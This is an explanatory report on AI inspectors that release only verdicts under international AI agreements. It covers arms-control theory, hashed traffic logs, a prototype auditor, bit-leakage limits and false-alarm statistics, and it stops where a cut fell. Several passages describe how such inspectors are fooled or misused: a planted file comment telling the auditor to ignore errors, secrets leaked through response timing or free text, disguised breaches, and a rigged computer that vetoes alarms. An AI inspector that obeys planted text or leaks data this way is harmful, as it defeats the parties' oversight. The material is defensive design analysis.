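# Evidence, appeal and false alarms when an inspector discloses only verdicts

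## Inspectors that report only breaches, and why their accusations are hard to prove

A verdict-only inspector examines confidential material and releases only a finding from a short agreed list, such as "compliant" or "breach". AI governance researchers have proposed using an AI system for this, so that rival states or companies could check whether the other side keeps to agreed limits without seeing its models, code or data. The idea draws on arms control and cryptography. Nobody has publicly reported rival states using such an AI inspector.

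Suppose two rival states have agreed to declare every AI training run above a certain size. Each lets an AI inspector read its data centers' job logs, code and lists of chips. The inspector runs on isolated computers from which only its verdict may leave, and the operators wipe its memory after each session. For most of a year the verdict is "compliant", and then it is "breach". The accused state denies any breach. The other state wants to know which training run broke the rules, which chips it used, and how the inspector reached its verdict, but the agreement forbids outsiders from opening the records.

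The state whose records the inspector reads is the inspected party and, once the inspector reports a breach, also the accused. The state that relies on the verdict, and would act on it, is the inspecting party. If the two cannot settle the matter, they may turn to an arbiter, a third party that decides whether the accusation is correct. Until someone confirms it, the accusation is only an alarm, and it may be a false alarm, meaning that the accused broke no rule. The months of "compliant" verdicts may also include missed violations, which are real breaches that the inspector did not flag. Outsiders have little evidence to judge by, because a guilty state and an innocent one would both deny the charge, and neither can support its denial without disclosing records that the agreement keeps confidential.

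### Why rivals would accept so little information

The case for an inspector that reports only breaches rests on an arms-control problem described in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). An inspector who enters a military base to look for banned missiles also learns where the base is weak. That knowledge gives the other side an advantage in a later war, so a state may refuse inspection even if it has nothing illegal to hide.

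Their model has two states. B could arm in secret, and A offers concessions in return for restraint. In each period a secret effort costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not succeeded, monitoring reveals it with probability τ. B keeps to the deal when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

Here *S* is the surplus both sides gain by avoiding an arms race or a war, *W* is what B can expect once it has armed, *V* is what B gets when A catches and punishes it, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the gain from cheating, minus its cost. Better monitoring raises τ and therefore the left side, so there is a minimum level of monitoring below which B gains by cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

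There is also a maximum, because the more B opens itself, the better A would do in a conflict, and past some point A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. A deal that depends on B's cooperation with monitoring is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. Coe and Vaynman tested this on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers. They chose these cases because they differ so much, so the cases show that the trade-off operates in varied circumstances, but not how often it is decisive.

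Iraq is the clearest example of a state that obstructed inspectors for reasons besides hiding weapons. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, yet it obstructed visits to presidential palaces and to its Special Security Office. That office was responsible for concealing weapons work, but it also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials read the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

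The negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty went better. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have seen too much. It later devised a sensor for a single missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. The sensor's output was close to that of a verdict-only inspector. But its task was far easier, because a banned missile differs physically from a permitted one, whereas deciding whether code amounts to prohibited research takes judgment, and judgments are easier to dispute than measurements.

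*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to AI and adds that better AI analysis makes it easier both to detect violations and to infer other things from the same records. On that reasoning, a more capable inspector is more dangerous to admit unless something limits what it can pass on. The most drastic limit is to let it report only a verdict.

Coe and Vaynman mention a third-party monitor that gets full access and reveals only whether the state complies. In principle this removes the trade-off, but they write that each side must trust the monitor in practice. A state may fear that the monitor is biased or that the adversary has infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly did with the United Nations commission in Iraq.

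Their model also leaves out the event that opened this section, because its monitoring can miss cheating but never produces a false accusation. According to a footnote, a modest rate of false alarms would not change the main results, but deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises, since a state that complies may be punished anyway. This matters a good deal for an inspector that offers no reasons, because nobody can weed out its errors by looking at the evidence.

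### Two secrets in one body of evidence

In an ordinary dispute over cheating, the accuser holds proof, such as a satellite photograph or an intercepted call, but hesitates to publish it because the accused would learn how to hide better. Coe and Vaynman call one form of this problem a "disclosure dilemma," in which a state that shows its evidence may lose the ability to catch the next violation.

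When an inspector discloses only its verdicts, most of the evidence stays with the accused party, which owns the records and can read them at any time. The inspecting party and the arbiter cannot see them, and showing them the records would expose the accused party's secrets, such as its models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) or its training methods.

The accused state has every log file but does not know which one triggered the verdict or which test it failed. An explanation would help an innocent state find the error, but it would also reveal the sensors, sources and tests behind the accusation, and a guilty state could plan its next violation around them.

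| Who would see the evidence | What it already has | What it would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting party | The verdict | The inspected party's secrets |
| Arbiter | The verdict and both sides' arguments | The inspected party's secrets, and the detection methods if it also examines the inspector |
| Accused | All of its own records | The detection methods |
| Public | The accusation and the denial | Both |

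A state will hesitate to admit an inspector whose tests it cannot examine, since the tests might extract more than they should. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND. The inspected party can confirm that a test returns only "pass" or "fail", so little information can leak, and the software can block tests that try to read the model's weights directly. Showing the tests to the inspected party would reassure it further, but would also make it easier to pass them while breaking the rule. Baker and colleagues tentatively suggest letting outsiders vet some details of the system and keeping others confidential.

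The choice of AI model raises the same difficulty. If anyone can download the inspector model, both sides can study it for hidden flaws, but the inspected party can also test disguises for a forbidden project on its own copy, as often as it likes, before the real inspection. Much of the work on disputed alarms tries to balance the risk of hidden flaws against the risk of evasion, for instance through staged disclosure, which releases evidence in agreed steps and only as far as the dispute requires.

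### Where the idea comes from

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) named the general aim "structured transparency" in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a standard, set in advance, of who can know what, when they can know it and what they may do with it. For example, a secret ballot reveals the count but not how each person voted, and a bomb-sniffing dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

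A sniffer dog, like the AI system, gives only a verdict and cannot explain its alarm. This hardly matters at an airport, because the guards open the bag. Rival states do not let each other make that kind of check, so an alarm is hard to prove.

Trask and colleagues divide the aim into five parts. For privacy, whoever processes the information should not see it, and whoever receives the result should not be able to work backward to the input. For verification, the input should be genuine, and the processing should be what the parties agreed on. The fifth part, flow governance, settles who may change the rules. A one-word verdict does very well on privacy because it gives the recipient almost nothing to work backward from. Settling a disputed alarm depends on verifying whether the inspector read the true records and applied the agreed rule to them.

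Disclosing less often makes a claim harder to prove. The paper gives the example of a driver's license, which reveals a name and an address to someone who only needs to check an age. Cutting out the date of birth would protect the rest, but no bar would accept the scrap of paper, because the date is credible only as part of the card. A report that says only "breach" is hard to prove for the same reason. One remedy is to let a trusted third party see the whole card, but that party would then know more than anyone else and could misuse the information. The paper calls this the recursive oversight problem.

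Cryptography can remove the need for the third party. One side can run agreed code on its private data and let the other verify the result without seeing the data, according to an article in Lawfare. This works when the parties can write the rule as an exact computation. Rules about AI research are often hard to write that way. For such cases, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind propose using a machine learning model as the trusted third party in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025).

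Shumailov and colleagues call the arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment. Their simplest example is an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt and an output limited to "first" or "second". The arrangement protects them if the model keeps no memory of what it has read, if they can verify that information flows only along agreed paths, and if the model is trustworthy and capable enough for the task. Shumailov and colleagues state that all three properties are only partly achievable today. They also concede that the guarantees are weaker than cryptographic ones, because they rest on assumptions about how a model behaves rather than on hard mathematical problems. An alarm from such an environment is therefore a model's judgment, and the other side may reasonably ask how good that judgment is.

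### AI auditors and human ones

Reports on AI treaties reached a similar design. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) observe that thorough tests of an AI model can require direct access to its weights, and that a government will find it hard to trust a foreign government's staff with that access. They suggest that the parties jointly build an "evaluations bot" that both trust. More generally, AI systems could process sensitive data and output only a result that is safe to share. They rated the feasibility of this as medium and put it one to four years away.

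Baker and colleagues compare three kinds of inspector. Software with fixed tests leaks little, but its designers must foresee every form that a violation might take. Human auditors can design a new test after seeing the last result, but they remember what they see. The parties could show them anything from a single yes or no to unlimited intermediate results, and in the extreme case could keep volunteer auditors in physical isolation. AI auditors adapt as people do, and the parties can erase their memory afterward. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post on strategy toward superintelligent AI, Hendrycks (2025) expects that AIs which inspect code and output "single-bit compliance signals" would make states much more willing to accept any transparency.

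The objections to AI inspectors are more about trust than skill. By 2026 companies were already adopting AI tools that review code for bugs and security holes, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that developers could adapt some of them to look for treaty violations. It proposes that AI screen all production and research code at high-risk organizations and report only findings that bear on compliance. Outside inspectors would have to verify that the right review happens every time it should. The reviewing AI would also have to avoid sabotaging the process and resist jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Resisting jailbreaks is hard because the inspected party writes the files that the AI reads.

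Wiping an AI auditor's memory also prevents anyone from questioning it about the session later, whereas an arbiter can question a human inspector years afterward about what was in the room. Any evidence a dispute will need therefore has to be recorded before the wipe.

Some proposals do without verdict-only inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes human inspectors with read-only access to a company's logs and internal communications, who could direct AI agents to search them and return possible violations for review. Scher and Thiergart likewise think that physical access can often replace immature technology. Such inspectors could show an arbiter exactly what they found, but they would also see nearly everything else, and Coe and Vaynman's history suggests that rivals would often refuse them. The choice depends on how much secrecy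 the parties will give up, which could change quickly after a serious accident.

### What exists and what remains a proposal

The components are at different stages of development. Some AI chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets only approved code touch the data and confirms afterward that this code produced the result. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations. The pilot tested the technology in practice, but the participants were cooperating, and Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could break current versions. They also say that many of the technologies in their paper still need to be built or stress-tested.

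*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) sketches a complete system that combines random sampling of records, isolated machines and memory wiping. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay about the design, relays Cankaya's caution that many pieces still need extensive work. In late November 2026, a group that includes Chinese and American researchers published the latest joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It reports that verification mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take further research, testing, and talks with public authorities and industry.

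## How an alarm is produced and what record it leaves

After a verdict-only inspector raises an alarm, both sides must argue from records made beforehand, because the inspector's memory is gone and a guilty state has reason to alter its files once it knows it is under suspicion. Designers therefore propose collecting evidence continuously, in a form that reveals nothing, and examining a small part of it later.

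A cryptographic commitment lets the inspected party fix the contents of a log without revealing them. It relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. If the inspected party hands over a log's hash in March, the inspecting party cannot use it to read the log. If a dispute arises in November, the inspected party must produce a log that gives the March hash, so it cannot substitute an altered version.

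A commitment makes later changes to data detectable, but it does not show that the data is true. A state can hash a false log, so the record's reliability depends heavily on where the hashing happens and who controls it.

### Recording traffic without reading it

In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes hashing network traffic outside the operator's control. Network taps, small devices attached to the cables, would hash everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers.

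Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot on those servers. The question and answer travel over the same cable, mixed with remote logins, file transfers and other customers' traffic. The tap splits this stream of bytes into groups of packets and hashes each group. Because the tap has fixed circuits and runs no software, an attacker has very little to exploit, but the tap also cannot detect where one file ends and the next begins.

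The tap sends the hashes over an optical fiber that splits in two, so both sides receive and store the same ones. The inspected party also recomputes every hash from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap sent only hashes. Each side records when each hash arrives. The tap adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.

A malicious tap could still hide a message in the rhythm or color of its light. The inspected party's equipment therefore converts the signal from light to electricity and back, and may release the hashes in batches or at random intervals. Because this equipment could alter the hashes, a second splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the inspecting party's device for comparison. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a gateway designed to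 remove any such hidden message. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The traffic itself stays with the inspected party, which either stores it or keeps the means to regenerate it exactly. Storage capacity limits where the taps can go. Baker and colleagues estimate that the links between AI servers carry on the order of 100 gigabytes a second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. Cankaya taps the slower link to the outside world, which also carries the questions and answers in readable form.

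The inspected party also writes a manifest, a list of what it claims the traffic contains. In an entry, the party might identify the bytes between two points in time as the answer to a particular request. Nobody has to trust the manifest, because a later check compares it with the data.

All this works only if the servers have no other way to communicate. Cankaya assumes guards, control over who enters the building, and sensors that listen for suspicious radio or sound signals. Those sensors are also verdict-only, sending the inspecting party nothing except an alarm. The taps record nothing about data centers the inspecting party does not know about, so finding those is a separate problem that a clean record from the known ones does not solve.

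### From a random challenge to a verdict

At any later time the inspecting party can pick some of the stored hashes at random and demand the data they were computed from. Cankaya calls this a challenge. The challenge travels over a one-way link into a sealed evaluation environment inside the inspected party's facility, where each side has a computer it trusts. Both computers receive identical inputs.

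The inspected party then supplies the matching traffic, its manifest entries, and the settings needed to repeat the computation. Each computer reassembles the files and checks them against the hashes and the manifest. It then reruns the declared computation and compares the result with what the cable carried. After that, each computer screens the reconstructed work against the rules. It might check whether the work was training or ordinary use, whether the model was on the approved list, and whether the answers served a forbidden purpose. The two computers compare verdicts, and the environment releases a result only if the verdicts match.

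By default, that result contains very little. If nothing is wrong, it might list only the hashes that the inspecting party challenged. If the work broke a rule, it could also identify the hashes of the suspicious data, which is the alarm. The inspecting party learns that certain hashes correspond to a breach. The accused can look up those hashes in its own archive and see which data the alarm concerns, though not what the screening software objected to. This is considerably better for an innocent state than a verdict of "breach" alone.

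Random sampling keeps the work manageable, although Cankaya still expects millions of computations to go through screening every day. If a share *f* of the recorded computations breaks a rule and the inspecting party examines *n* of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If one computation in 1,000 is a violation, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Cankaya argues that this favors the inspecting party, because a state that wants to cheat in secret fails if inspectors catch it once. The calculation assumes that the screening detects every violation in the sample. A state that cheats rarely or disguises its cheating well faces a much smaller risk.

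The two main checks produce quite different kinds of evidence. Repeating a computation is close to a measurement, provided that the same inputs always give the same output. An AI system can produce slightly different numbers when the same question is run again, so an accused state could blame any mismatch on this variation. But *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that current software for running AI models gives identical results, down to the last bit, if the person repeating the run knows a few key settings. One is how many requests the chips were handling together, which can be recorded as one extra number for each pass through the model. An earlier method that made results independent of this setting slowed the system by about 20 percent.

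Screening is a judgment, and comparing the two computers' verdicts leaves it just as open to dispute. If both computers run the same AI model on the same input, matching verdicts confirm that neither machine malfunctioned or cheated, but both would repeat any mistake the model makes.

Cankaya also wants the screening to be retroactive. As long as the hashes and data survive, the inspecting party can recheck old records with newer software, so a cheater has to guess what future tools will detect. The accused could therefore face an alarm over work that passed inspection a year earlier, with no change in the facts.

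### Checks that stop early

A check can also end before the two computers agree on a verdict, in one of three ways.

If the inspected party fails to produce the data, or produces data that do not match the hash, Cankaya treats the challenge as failed outright. This means that the inspected party cannot or will not show what its cables carried, but not that the missing data broke a rule, since a failed disk would leave the same gap. Blaming the tap would be hard, however, because the inspected party recomputed the hash when the tap first sent it and could have objected then.

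Alternatively, the data may match the hash while the repeated computation gives a different output. The inspected party may have declared false settings or run something other than what it claimed, but a technical fault in the setup could cause the same mismatch. A mismatch therefore justifies an investigation but not, by itself, an accusation. Cankaya leaves open what the investigation would involve, calling it partly a political question.

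The third possibility is that the two computers disagree. Only the fact of the disagreement then leaves the environment, and this also leads to an investigation. At least one machine has failed or been tampered with, and neither side learns anything reliable about the suspected breach.

The environment releases an alarm only if both parties' computers agree, so the accused can hardly claim that the inspecting party's machine invented the result. But this rule also gives the accused a veto. A state could program its computer never to return "breach", and every real violation would then end as a disagreement. The inspecting party could abuse the rule as well, because it can gain one bit of information by triggering a fault on purpose. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate, which works only if they can tell honest errors from cheating reasonably often.

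### A language model that answers in one word

Cankaya's system exists only as a design, but Rowstron (2026) built a working prototype of the screening step at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, and describes it in *Agentic Witnessing*. A language model reads a private collection of files and answers questions about it, and a fixed filter blocks any answer other than True, False, Unsure or Error.

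Three AI agents take part. One works for the inspecting party and breaks a broad question into small ones. Another works for the inspected party and hands over files on request. The third is the inspector, which Rowstron calls the auditor. It operates between the other two inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that the machine's owner cannot look into. The inspected party sets limits at the start, for example 40 questions per session and 50 file requests per question.

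Before the first question, the inspected party hashes every file and then hashes the list of those hashes. The result, combined with a signed ticket that states the session's limits, starts a chain:

*H*₀ = hash(file-list hash, ticket)

*H*ᵢ = hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁, request *i*, reply *i*)

Each new code depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can later remove a request or alter a reply without breaking the chain. Both sides keep their own copy and sign it as they go. If the inspected party swaps a file during the session, the file no longer matches the list and the inspection stops.

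After each answer, the inspected party signs the latest code together with the verdict, acknowledging that it showed this evidence and that the auditor reached this verdict. The inspecting party receives a signed certificate. When the session ends, the auditor also writes a full report with its reasoning and encrypts it with the inspected party's key. Both sides get a copy, but only the inspected party can open it. An innocent state could open the report in front of an arbiter to show where the auditor went wrong. A guilty state would leave it encrypted, and so might an innocent one whose report contains real secrets.

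The auditor can still be jailbroken, for example by a comment in a file that tells it to ignore errors. Rowstron argues that this leaves a trace, because the planted text becomes part of the signed chain. But the inspected party stores that file and holds the key to the report, so the trace will deter that party only if somebody can later force it to open both.

For the accuracy tests, Rowstron took 21 published computer science papers with public code and treated the code as secret. The system had to answer five questions about each paper: whether the code did what the paper described, whether the paper's results came from it, whether it was complete and tested, whether it was production or prototype quality, and whether any cryptography in it was correct.

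On the first two questions, the system answered "yes" 37 times out of 42 when given the right paper, and a human check suggested that the other five answers were also correct. Given a randomly chosen wrong paper, it answered "no" all 42 times. This control was easy, since a state hiding a violation would make its files resemble permitted work as closely as it could. The system also passed a subtler test by accident. An early draft of Rowstron's own paper described a limit on questions that he had not yet programmed, and the system reported that the limit was missing.

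The other three questions concern only the code, so changing the paper should not have changed their answers, but 18 of the 63 answers (29 percent) changed. Rowstron gives the share as less than 20 percent, which is correct for all 105 answers in the run. He attributes the changes to borderline cases. If an inspector's verdict changed that often on the same files, an accused state would have a good argument against the verdict.

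Rowstron also gave Google's coding tool Gemini CLI full access to the code and papers and asked it to review the original answers. It agreed with every answer to the first two questions and objected to 11 answers to the rest. One objection concerned bpftime, a program the first system had faulted for insecure homemade cryptography. Gemini CLI found only correct use of a standard library. If Gemini CLI was right, this was a small false alarm. In three other cases the two systems gave the same one-word answer, but Gemini CLI found mistakes in the reasons, which someone who saw only the verdict would not notice. One answer had named the wrong main programming language and overlooked the actual tests.

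These figures are only a rough guide to accuracy, because Rowstron did not check every statement by hand and both systems relied on Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so they may share blind spots. He also simulated the secure enclave, because his computer's processor lacked the feature, and the auditor sent file contents to Google's model over the internet. Rival states would not accept that arrangement. They would need a capable model inside the enclave, but the small models that fit there more easily perform worse.

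### How much the answers can leak

The cap on answers allows an exact limit on what the inspecting party can extract. A choice among four possible answers carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. For *K* questions the most that can leak is

*K* × log₂ 4 = 2*K* bits

Rowstron's 40 questions therefore give at most 80 bits, or ten bytes, and 10,000 questions would give at most 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes.

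Only cleverly chosen questions would reach this ceiling. If the inspector only answered "compliant" or "breach", and 99 percent of the answers were "compliant", each answer would carry about 0.08 bits on average, and ten thousand answers would carry about 100 bytes. A hostile inspecting party would ask questions whose answers it could not predict, such as whether the first digit of a secret key is 1. Rowstron's limit protects a 256-bit key within one session, but four sessions of 80 bits each could reveal all of it. The parties therefore have to set the limit for the whole life of the agreement.

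Baker and colleagues note that a yes or no reveals one bit, while copying a large model's weights or a full dataset may take terabytes. They warn that even kilobytes could reveal algorithms or small amounts of training or user data. By that standard, 10,000 four-way answers are a real risk, because they can hold 2.5 kilobytes. That is far too little for the weights, since one terabyte is 400 million times as much, but it is about a page of plain text, enough to describe a new training method.

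The number of bits disclosed also doesn't measure how valuable they are. In a test on Rowstron's own code, the inspecting party's agent wrote a full paragraph on which parts of the system existed after eight questions, which disclosed at most 16 bits. It could do this because it already had the paper and knew what to ask. Similarly, a state that suspects a rival of using a particular technique could confirm it with one question. Rowstron suggests that the inspected party could approve each question beforehand, which would block such probing but also reveal the tests to that party.

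Pointing to the suspicious data in Cankaya's system takes little information. Naming one record out of a sample of 3,000 takes fewer than 12 bits. That is more than a one-word verdict takes, but it may be far more useful to an accused state trying to find an error.

The limit covers only the official output. An inspector can also reveal information about a file through how long it takes to respond. Rowstron proposes a fixed response time, for example 20 minutes, but did not build it. Free text is even harder to control. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) note that a model inside a secure enclave can leak secrets through its ordinary written answers. They train the model to resist this and add a monitor that rewrites suspicious passages. Their tests found negligible leakage, but this result depends on the monitor recognizing secrets. With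 a fixed list of answers, anyone can calculate the most bits an answer can reveal without having to recognize secrets.

### What a nuclear "no-go" tells an inspector

Arms control researchers faced the same problem with warheads. To confirm that an object is a real warhead, an inspector has to measure its radiation, but detailed measurements reveal how the weapon works. The researchers developed an information barrier, electronics or software that hides the raw data and shows only a result. Two American systems, CIVET and TRIS, measured warheads behind such a barrier and gave the inspector only a go or no-go.

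There are two ways to decide what counts as a "go". One is to test for attributes, general properties that a warhead should have. The barrier then gives a pass or fail for each, according to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017). The other is to compare the object with a template, a warhead that both sides have accepted as genuine. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) describes how inspectors might get a template by taking a random warhead from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, since a country that relies on its missiles has little reason to put fakes on them.

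From a "no-go", the inspector learns that the object failed the test but very little about why. The object may be a fake, or a real warhead that gave an odd reading because of its age or container. The detector may have drifted, or the template may be wrong. The detailed radiation reading would help distinguish these explanations, but the barrier is there to hide it. A separate result for each attribute helps somewhat, because the inspector then knows which property was missing.

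More detailed results also leak more information. If one attribute is a minimum mass of plutonium, a single result shows only whether the mass is above the threshold. But if the inspector could repeat the test with thresholds it chose, each result could halve the remaining range, and ten results could narrow it about a thousandfold. The attributes therefore have to be broad. Broad tests are easier for a fake to pass, which is one of the main arguments for templates.

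The electronics were also a problem, because a rigged barrier could leak secrets to the inspector or pass a fake warhead. Cankaya writes that researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic systems both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Some researchers no longer use digital electronics for this. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports a complete measuring chain with no digital logic, software or programmable parts. An AI inspector that judges code, by contrast, requires some of the most complicated software in existence.

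Two measurements of the same warhead never match exactly, so some "no-go" results come from chance. AI inspection has an advantage here, because rerunning the same software on stored data, with the right settings, produces exactly the same result. This rules out random noise as an explanation, but not a consistent mistake.

### What remains for a dispute

Together, the designs of Cankaya and Rowstron would leave the following evidence after an alarm.

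| Record | Who holds it | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the traffic | Both sides | Whether data produced later are the original | Reveal nothing about content |
| Arrival times of the hashes | Each side, by its own clock | Roughly when the traffic passed | Batching and random delays blur the time |
| Manifest | Accused | What the accused claimed at the time | May be false |
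| Traffic and run settings | Accused | What actually happened, once somebody examines them | The accused can lose or destroy them |
| Verdict and flagged hashes | Both sides | Which data the alarm concerns | Give no reasons |
| Log of the inspector's reasoning | Both sides, but only the accused can open it | How the inspector reached its verdict | The accused may refuse to open it |

An arbiter would also need to know which inspector ran, because a later version of the same model might reach a different verdict. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) show how to record this. Their system loads an AI model and a test into a secure enclave and produces one overall score. The enclave then signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model, test program and test data, and publishes the statement in a public log. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving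 car could use such a record in court after an accident to prove that the car's model had passed its audit. The same method could record which model, instructions and rule wording the inspector used.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype tested a compressed version of a small model on ordinary processors, at 21.7 times the cost of using a graphics chip. It also requires everyone to trust the company that made the secure hardware, in this case Amazon. Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust any commercial supplier this far, so his design gives each side its own computer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose which maker's signature to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the secret data.

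Most of these records lose their value if the accused no longer has the traffic. The hashes would still prove that something is missing, and the accused would fail the challenge under Cankaya's rules, but nobody could establish what the data contained. Cankaya has the inspected party keep the data "for as long as needed". An agreement would have to specify a number of years, long enough to cover alarms that newer software raises about old records.

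## How many alarms would be false

How many alarms a verdict-only inspector raises, and how many of them are false, depends on a few numbers that the parties can discuss before the first inspection. Even if the inspector judges almost every item correctly, nearly all of its alarms can be false, because it reads so many compliant items for each real breach.

Suppose an AI inspector screens one million items a day, such as log entries or computations, and one of them breaks a rule. The inspector flags 90 percent of real breaches and wrongly flags one compliant item in 10,000. The rates are illustrative, but the volume fits Cankaya's expectation that millions of computations will be screened each day. The inspector would raise an average of about 100 false alarms and 0.9 true ones a day, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be true.

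Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the share of alarms that are true:

share true = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*]

The share of alarms that are real breaches depends on *p*, the share of items that are real breaches; *d*, the probability that the inspector flags a breach; and *a*, the probability that the inspector flags a compliant item. With *p* = 0.000001, *d* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.0001, only 0.9 percent of alarms are real breaches. A government could truthfully announce that its inspector clears 99.99 percent of compliant items, and many listeners would wrongly conclude that an alarm is 99.99 percent certain to be a real breach.

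Even an inspector that flagged every breach would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 1 percent. Reading a random tenth of the items would leave that share the same, because false alarms would fall to ten a day and the chance of catching the breach would fall to 9 percent.

The frequency of breaches matters far more. With 100 breaches a day, 47 percent of alarms would be true, but with one breach a year, only about one in 40,000 would be. Nobody knows the real frequency, since the inspector's job is to find it out. An inspecting party that suspects constant cheating and an accused party that insists it never cheats can therefore agree on every error rate and still draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm.

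### Checking twice

An inspector can reduce false alarms by rechecking each flagged item and counting an alarm only if both checks agree. Suppose the recheck also catches 90 percent of breaches and wrongly flags one compliant item in 1,000. If its errors are independent of the screening's errors, about 0.1 false alarms a day remain, along with 0.81 true ones. The share of alarms that are true rises from 0.9 percent to 89 percent, but the two checks together catch 81 percent of breaches instead of 90 percent.

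Now suppose that half of the screening's false alarms recur in the recheck. Fifty false alarms a day remain, and only 1.6 percent of the remaining alarms are true. This recheck multiplies the odds that an alarm is true by 1.8, compared with 900 for an independent recheck.

Testing the recheck on its own would not reveal the problem. If it were run on all million items, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them, and only 50 of those need to be items that the screening also flagged. Both cases are therefore consistent with the same false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. For even half of the surviving alarms to be true, fewer than one in 100 of the screening's false alarms can recur in the recheck. Establishing that requires running both checks on the same compliant items and counting the errors they share.

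Copies of one AI model are a poor choice for the recheck, because an exact copy repeats every false alarm. Rewording the question or adding randomness may change the answer on borderline items, but it does much less to correct errors caused by a gap in the model's training. If the training data contained few examples of legitimate weather simulations running on thousands of chips, every copy may mistake one for a secret training run.

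Models from different companies probably share fewer errors than copies of one model, but their developers train them on much of the same public text and code, and they all read the same evidence. If a log omits the fact that would explain a strange job, or the rule is ambiguous, two unrelated models can easily make the same mistake, and so can two people. A disguise that fools one copy of a model also fools the other copies, so they all miss the same violations.

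Independent models would also be a problem in Cankaya's design, where any disagreement between the two parties' computers leads to an investigation. Two independent models with the error rates above would disagree about 1,100 times a day if both read everything, and about 100 times a day if the second read only what the first flagged. The parties would have to treat most disagreements as acquittals, so an accused state could more easily veto a true alarm.

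Rechecking an alarm against a different kind of evidence is more promising. Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Power readings and whistleblower reports are not subject to a language model's errors in reading code. But one innocent cause can still set off several layers at once. For example, a large scientific computation might resemble AI training in both the power readings and the logs the model reads.

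### Where to draw the line

An inspector usually has some degree of suspicion about an item rather than certainty, and somebody has to decide how much suspicion is enough for an alarm. Raising that threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed violations.

To put numbers on this, suppose the inspector gives each item a suspicion score. The scores of compliant items follow a bell curve, and the scores of breaches follow another of the same width, centered five standard deviations higher. A threshold that flags one compliant item in 10,000 then catches 90 percent of breaches, as in the example. Moving the threshold gives these results for a million items and one breach a day:

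| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Breaches caught | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 97% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 77% | 7% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 60% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 42% | 81% |

An independent recheck does better than any threshold in the table because it adds information, which changing the threshold does not. With the recheck, 89 percent of alarms were true, and the two checks together still caught 81 percent of breaches.

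The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which test catches the most breaches for a given false-alarm rate. In this test, the inspector compares how probable the evidence would be if the item were a breach with how probable it would be if the item were compliant, and raises an alarm when the first probability exceeds the second by a fixed factor. The chosen false-alarm rate determines the factor. The theorem does not determine which rate to choose, since that depends on how much harm a false accusation does compared with a missed violation.

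It also requires knowing what evidence of a breach looks like, and a state that breaks the rules will try to make its files look compliant. If disguise lowers the average breach from five standard deviations above the average compliant item to three, the threshold that caught 90 percent of breaches catches 24 percent.

### When the inspected party chooses whether to cheat

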